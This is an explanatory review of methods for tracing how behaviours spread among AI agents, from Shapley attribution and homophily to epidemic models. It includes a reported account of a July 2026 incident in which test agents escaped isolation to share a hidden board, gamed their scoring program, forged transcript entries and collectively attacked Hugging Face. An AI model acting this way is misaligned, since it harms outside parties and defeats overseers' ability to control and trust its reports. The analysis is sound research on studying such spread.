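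A stricter test would use a simulation whose rules contradict common sense, or give the variables meaningless names. If CAMO still recovered the graph, that would suggest its success depends less on familiar stories.

### Sharing an outcome among agents

Several agents often produce an outcome together, and removing them one at a time can then give misleading answers. Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, divides the outcome among agents with Shapley values, which come from game theory. If *Y*(*S*) is the outcome when only the agents in group *S* are active, agent *i* receives

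$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq A\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\left[Y(S\cup\{i\})-Y(S)\right]$$

where *A* is the set of all *N* agents. The bracket is the difference that agent *i* makes to a particular group. The weights make the sum equal to *i*'s average contribution if the agents joined the team one by one in a random order.

Suppose the outcome is 1 if the team starts to skip its slow tests and 0 otherwise.

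| When the team skips its tests | Effect of removing each agent alone | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both active | A 1, B 1 | A 1/2, B 1/2 |
| A or B is active | A 0, B 0 | A 1/2, B 1/2 |
| A is active, and so is B or C | A 1, B 0, C 0 | A 2/3, B 1/6, C 1/6 |

In the last row, A might discover the flag while B and C each have a channel to the rest of the team. A makes the difference in four of the six possible orders of joining, and B and C in one each. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, unlike the effects of single removals. They divide up responsibility but don't identify which intervention would work. The values are the same in the first two rows, although an operator could stop the behaviour by removing either agent in the first and would have to remove both in the second.

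MACIE also gives each pair of agents a synergy score, meant to be positive when they complement each other and negative when one makes the other redundant. As printed, the formula reverses the signs for these examples, giving −1 in the first row, where both agents are necessary, and +1 in the second, where either is enough.

The exact calculation needs the outcome for every possible group of agents. *N* agents can form 2 to the power *N* groups, which is 1,024 for ten agents and over a billion for 30. At 150 replays per group, ten agents would need 153,600 replays. The usual shortcut is to average over a random sample of groups or orders. Weinberg suggests sampling about *N* log *N* groups, or 23 for ten agents. As printed, MACIE's procedure adds up the sampled contributions without scaling up for the unsampled groups, so its values would be too small, although the agents' relative shares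 would still be right on average.

Shah applied a sampled version to steps instead of agents, in an artificial system where two steps caused a failure only in combination. The estimates for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45, each close to half the true total of 0.91. For MACIE, Weinberg reports an average absolute score of 5.07 with a standard deviation below 0.05, which shows that the scores are stable but not that they are correct.

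MACIE "removes" an agent by making it follow a baseline policy throughout the run, such as random actions, no action or an earlier, weaker policy. It predicts how the other agents would respond using a causal model learned from the log, rather than re-running them, so a hidden common cause in the log can distort the attribution. The predictions are also likely to be poor for groups unlike any in the log, such as two active agents out of ten.

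The choice of baseline can change the answer even with perfect replays. If an idle agent replaces the one that discovered the flag, the others have more work and may look for shortcuts of their own. A random agent might break the code. A fresh copy of the same model might find the flag again, and then the original agent would get little of the blame. The right baseline is a fresh copy for an operator deciding whether to restart an agent, and an idle agent for one deciding whether to shut it down.

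## Spread observed without an experiment: Moltbook and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Investigators often arrive after the agents have stopped, with a record of what happened and no way to run it again. Nobody assigned who read what, so the agents that read about a habit may differ from those that didn't. Shalizi and Thomas's argument that unrecorded homophily can then pass for contagion fits in a small diagram, shown here for two of the agents that skip slow tests:

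```
A's tuning  -->  A uses the flag in hour 1
    |
    v
A and B share a channel
    ^
    |
B's tuning  -->  B uses the flag in hour 2
```

The causal graph has no arrow from A's behaviour to B's. But if the operator puts agents with similar tuning in the same channel, agents that share a channel will have correlated tuning. A's use of the flag is then evidence about A's tuning, and so about B's tuning and what B will do next. An analyst who studies only connected pairs can't avoid this correlation, because the pairs were chosen for sharing a channel.

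Suppose half of the agents like shortcuts and use the flag in 80% of hours, the other half use it in 20%, and channels join only agents of the same kind. B then uses the flag in hour 2 with probability 0.68 if A used it in hour 1, and 0.32 if A didn't, although neither affects the other. Conditioning on B's own past, as transfer entropy does, doesn't remove the difference. If B used the flag in hour 1, the two probabilities are 0.76 and 0.50. A longer history of B would narrow the difference by revealing more about which kind of agent it is.

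In 2009, Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan tried to reduce the problem by matching, in a study of how a mobile application spread through an instant-messaging network of 27.4 million people. They compared users whose friends had adopted the application with users whose friends hadn't, but who seemed equally likely to have friends who adopted it, based on their recorded characteristics and behaviour. Homophily explained more than half of the apparent contagion. The rest can still include homophily on unrecorded traits. With AI agents, an analyst could match on model version, task and tools, but not on undisclosed fine-tuning.

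A shared base model makes the problem worse. Two copies of one model with similar tasks may well invent the same odd shortcut separately, whereas copying is a fairly good explanation when two people come up with one. But as long as an agent's weights stay fixed, other agents can affect it only through its context, the text and data it works from. So if a complete log shows that B read nothing from A, and nothing that A had affected, A didn't influence B.

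### Posts without a reading history

Outside researchers do not have this advantage on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its public pages show what an account wrote but not what it read. An agent may pick up a phrase from a post it never replied to, or use the same phrase without having seen the post.

Each agent also has a human owner, who can tell it what to write and may run several agents. If ten accounts start to promote the same belief, they may have copied each other or have the same owner. Owners can also read the site, so a behaviour could pass from an agent to a person and then to that person's agent. A graph of replies would not show this route.

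To study spread on Moltbook properly, researchers would need to know who owned each account, what instructions the owner gave the agent, and what the agent had read. Posting times are a weaker substitute. Regular intervals suggest an agent running on a schedule and irregular ones suggest a person intervening, but an agent reacting to events can also post irregularly.

Similar doubts apply to DSEWiki, a public wiki with about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board. This makes the agents' claims more credible but doesn't confirm who wrote any particular post.

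### Who joined the attack on Hugging Face?

Investigators had much better records of the July 2026 incident. OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit software flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Many found a way to exchange messages on an unsanctioned board, and a large group went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

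About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI selected most of these transcripts by searching for the board's name. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and flagged the agents that attacked Hugging Face or did work clearly intended to help the attack. The figure of 700 comes from this classification. The investigators checked some of the model's work by hand but don't give an error rate.

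To check whether the transcripts covered most of the agents, they took 100 randomly chosen messages and traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely author. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. Any account of who influenced whom based on that set would have been badly incomplete.

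Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it, some perhaps only briefly. The share among all 1,200 agents was 58% (700 agents), but this understates how readily agents joined, because not all 1,200 were running when the attack began.

METR had a model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could assign more than one motive to each agent.

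| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. They also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it may have accepted some of the agents' justifications too easily.

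### Influence or a shared goal?

The first row of the table seems to show a shared goal rather than contagion. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and their goal was to trick the program that would score them. Since they shared a model and a problem, they could have arrived at this goal separately.

The agents had been pursuing their shared goal for more than two days before the attack, so the goal can't explain why hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face on the same morning. On 11 July, one agent found a way into the company's systems, and another reproduced it and posted the result on the message board. The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack then climbed from about 20% to over 90%. The transcripts show agents reading about the discovery and dropping other work. Messages on the board therefore probably drew most of them in, and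 the shared goal probably made them receptive.

The effect of the news is harder to separate from the effect of seeing other agents take part. An agent might have joined because the discovery looked useful, or because so many peers were already involved. One agent mentioned both its own problem and its peers in its reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An experiment to estimate an adoption kernel could separate the two effects by varying the number of peers while keeping the news the same, but on the board, the number of participants and the amount of useful information grew together.

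Agents could also dissuade each other from acting. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected on ethical grounds, and the first agent dropped the idea. However, METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did.

The investigators had no comparison group of agents that never used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but it selected the transcripts because they mentioned the board or showed signs of the intrusion. The investigators therefore can't tell from these records how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without the board. Replays could have helped, but METR couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

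At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process had ended their runs. This accident was close to an experiment in removing the coordinators, because the agents that stopped included all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply, but this doesn't prove that the coordinators had been driving the others, because many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment and the attack had failed to produce what the agents were looking for.

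### Copying and reinvention on the same board

The agents' smaller habits on the board are easier to trace than the attack. One was the personal mailbox, a place on the board where others could leave messages for a particular agent. An agent created the first known mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main list had become too long. METR believes the second agent invented the idea independently because, in its reasoning, it described the mailbox as a possible new convention.

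A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after the second. Seven minutes later, another agent inspected it, noted the "new convention" and made its own mailbox. This is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes. Someone with only a graph of mailbox use over time would probably name the agent with the unused mailbox as the source.

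Agents could also be wrong about their own influence. When the agent that started the main board saw others posting there, it concluded that many of them had discovered messaging at the same time, although its own message had inspired at least some of them. It also didn't know that other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, so its own board was a reinvention.

Some agents learned to forge entries in their own transcripts to try to fool the scoring program. At least three seem to have done this before the agent whose method spread. METR suggests this may be because the earlier agents didn't post a version that was easy to reuse, or because the reconstructed times contain errors. At least 96 transcripts contained forged entries. The forgeries that investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, but they show that an agent's log isn't always a reliable record of what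 it did.

The agents on the board believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to see whether they had cheated, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. A shared mistake is often good evidence of copying, as when two students give the same wrong answer in an exam. Here it is weak evidence, because agents had read the same research paper describing the test. They also repeated the belief to each other, so a given agent could have picked it up from the paper or from another agent.

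On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen did so in less than two and a half hours. Agents that rediscovered the board after 13 July picked up the practice from the old messages. Agents can therefore learn a habit from a written record long after the original exchange, and an analysis that looks back only a few steps would miss this influence.

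### Over a million possible links

Running a statistical test on every pair of agents would be a poor substitute for this detective work because it would produce too many false links. 1,200 agents form 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 directed pairs. Even if no agent influenced another, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 72,000 links.

If 5,000 pairs were really linked and the test detected half of them, it would report about 74,000 links, of which only about 3% would be real. A Bonferroni correction would remove nearly all the false links, but it would need about 29 million shuffles for each pair.

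Each agent also produced little data, an average of about 58 messages and files over five days. If an analyst divided the period into hours, many would contain nothing from either agent in a pair. The transcripts contain far more actions than the board contains posts, but they didn't record when each action happened. METR estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When the investigators hid known times and estimated them again, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An error that large could easily reverse which agent appears to have influenced the other.

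Even the 5% false-positive rate is optimistic, because nearly every agent on the board shifted towards the same subject on 11 July. An ordinary shuffle test might therefore flag most pairs of agents, as it did with the unconnected Q-learners.

An analyst with good logs can avoid most of these tests by considering only pairs in which one agent read the other's messages. If each agent had read messages from 20 others, testing the remaining 24,000 pairs would produce about 1,200 false links. METR also used a model to match important messages to the agents that read them, then score each reading from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the reader did. The scores are useful for choosing which messages to investigate, but they depend on the model's guess about what the reader would have done without the message.

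Some systems record the connections directly. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied groups of 8 to 512 agents in which every claim listed the earlier claims it built on. They could therefore reconstruct cascades from more than 1.5 million interactions without estimating who had responded to whom. They found that claims with a lot of early follow-up tended to attract more later, which they describe as consistent with reinforcement. However, a claim's quality might explain both its early and later follow-up, just as homophily can explain why connected agents behave alike.

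### Pooling agents into groups

Another option is to look for influence between groups rather than individual agents. Borge-Holthoefer, Perra and colleagues (2015), in *The Dynamic of Information-Driven Coordination Phenomena*, did this with Twitter posts about five events, including protests in Spain and Brazil and the discovery of the Higgs boson. They combined the posts by region or country, which gave 52 to 97 time series per event. They replaced the activity counts with a small set of symbols, so that large regions wouldn't dominate, and calculated the transfer entropy between every pair of series.

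In four of the five events, a few places appeared to lead at first, and influence became roughly equal in both directions around the time of the main event. The time interval at which the most transfer was measured also became shorter as the event approached. The exception was Google's purchase of Motorola, a useful contrast because it was a surprise announcement from outside. When the analysis of direction was repeated with randomised series for the two protests, the shift disappeared.

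These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is pure noise, but they don't rule out a common cause. In Spain, national media began covering the protests soon after the first demonstrations on 15 May 2011. If every city then reacted to the same broadcasts, transfer between cities could look equal in both directions even if the cities had little influence on each other.

For the agents on the board, pooling would make the numbers much more manageable:

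| Unit of analysis | Directed pairs | False links at 5% | Items per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 single agents | 1,438,800 | about 72,000 | 58 |
| 60 groups of 20 | 3,540 | 177 | about 1,170 |
| 30 groups of 40 | 870 | about 44 | about 2,330 |

The analyst would have to group the agents by something fixed before the attack, such as their task or launch time. Grouping them by when they joined would predetermine the result. Pooling also doesn't remove the shared drift, and it hides any spread within a group. It might show that agents from one launch tended to lead those from another, but it wouldn't show that one agent copied a mailbox from another.

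### Measuring seeding, exposure and adoption separately

Wu and colleagues (September 2026) compare the spread of unsafe behaviour to an epidemic. An agent first has to start behaving unsafely by itself, which they call accidental mutation. Other agents must then be exposed to the behaviour and adopt it. An affected agent recovers when it corrects itself or somebody stops it.

Each part has its own probability. If an agent has a small chance *p* of starting the behaviour at each of *M* independent decisions, the chance of at least one seed is

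$$P_{\text{seed}} = 1-(1-p)^M$$

With *p* at 1 in 100,000 and 1,200 agents making 100 decisions each, this is about 70%. Whether the seed then grows depends on

$$R_0 = d\,q$$

where *d* is the number of agents that an affected agent exposes before it recovers or is stopped, and *q* is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the behaviour. If *d* is 3 and *q* is 0.25, then $R_0$ is 0.75, and an outbreak reaches four agents on average, including the first. If *q* rises to 0.4, then $R_0$ is 1.2 and the behaviour can keep spreading. A message board makes *d* much larger. If 500 agents read a post, $R_0$ is 5 even when only 1% of them adopt what it describes.

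Wu and colleagues tested exposure and adoption separately. For exposure, they examined public software for running agent tests and confirmed that supposedly separate runs could exchange information in one common default set-up. For adoption, they gave agents 20 tasks in three forms: a normal request, a direct request to do something harmful, and an unfinished record of an agent already doing the harmful thing, followed by an instruction to continue. In the four main model set-ups, agents caused harm in 0–5% of tasks with the normal request and 40–95% of tasks with the unfinished record. The rates with the unfinished record were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than those with the direct request.

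The difference between the normal tasks and the unfinished records is large enough to be convincing even with only 20 tasks. The normal tasks are much weaker evidence of how often seeds appear, since even a model that caused no harm in 20 attempts could have a true rate of up to 14%. The unfinished record is a stronger form of exposure than a post on a board, because it makes the harmful action look like the agent's own work in progress. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe a behaviour spreading from agent to agent, and they didn't measure *d* or the rate of recovery.

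The Hugging Face records fill some of these gaps. They show when each agent found the board and when it joined the attack, which shows that adoption after exposure was high. But they contain little evidence about recovery, because many agents stopped when their runs ended and Hugging Face later locked out the rest.

OpenAI may be able to supply the missing comparison group, because it gave some tasks to several agents. It could compare agents that found the board with agents from the same launch that had the same model, task and budget but never found it. The agents that found it may still have been more inclined to look for ways to cheat, so it would also help to compare both groups' behaviour before the first group found the board.
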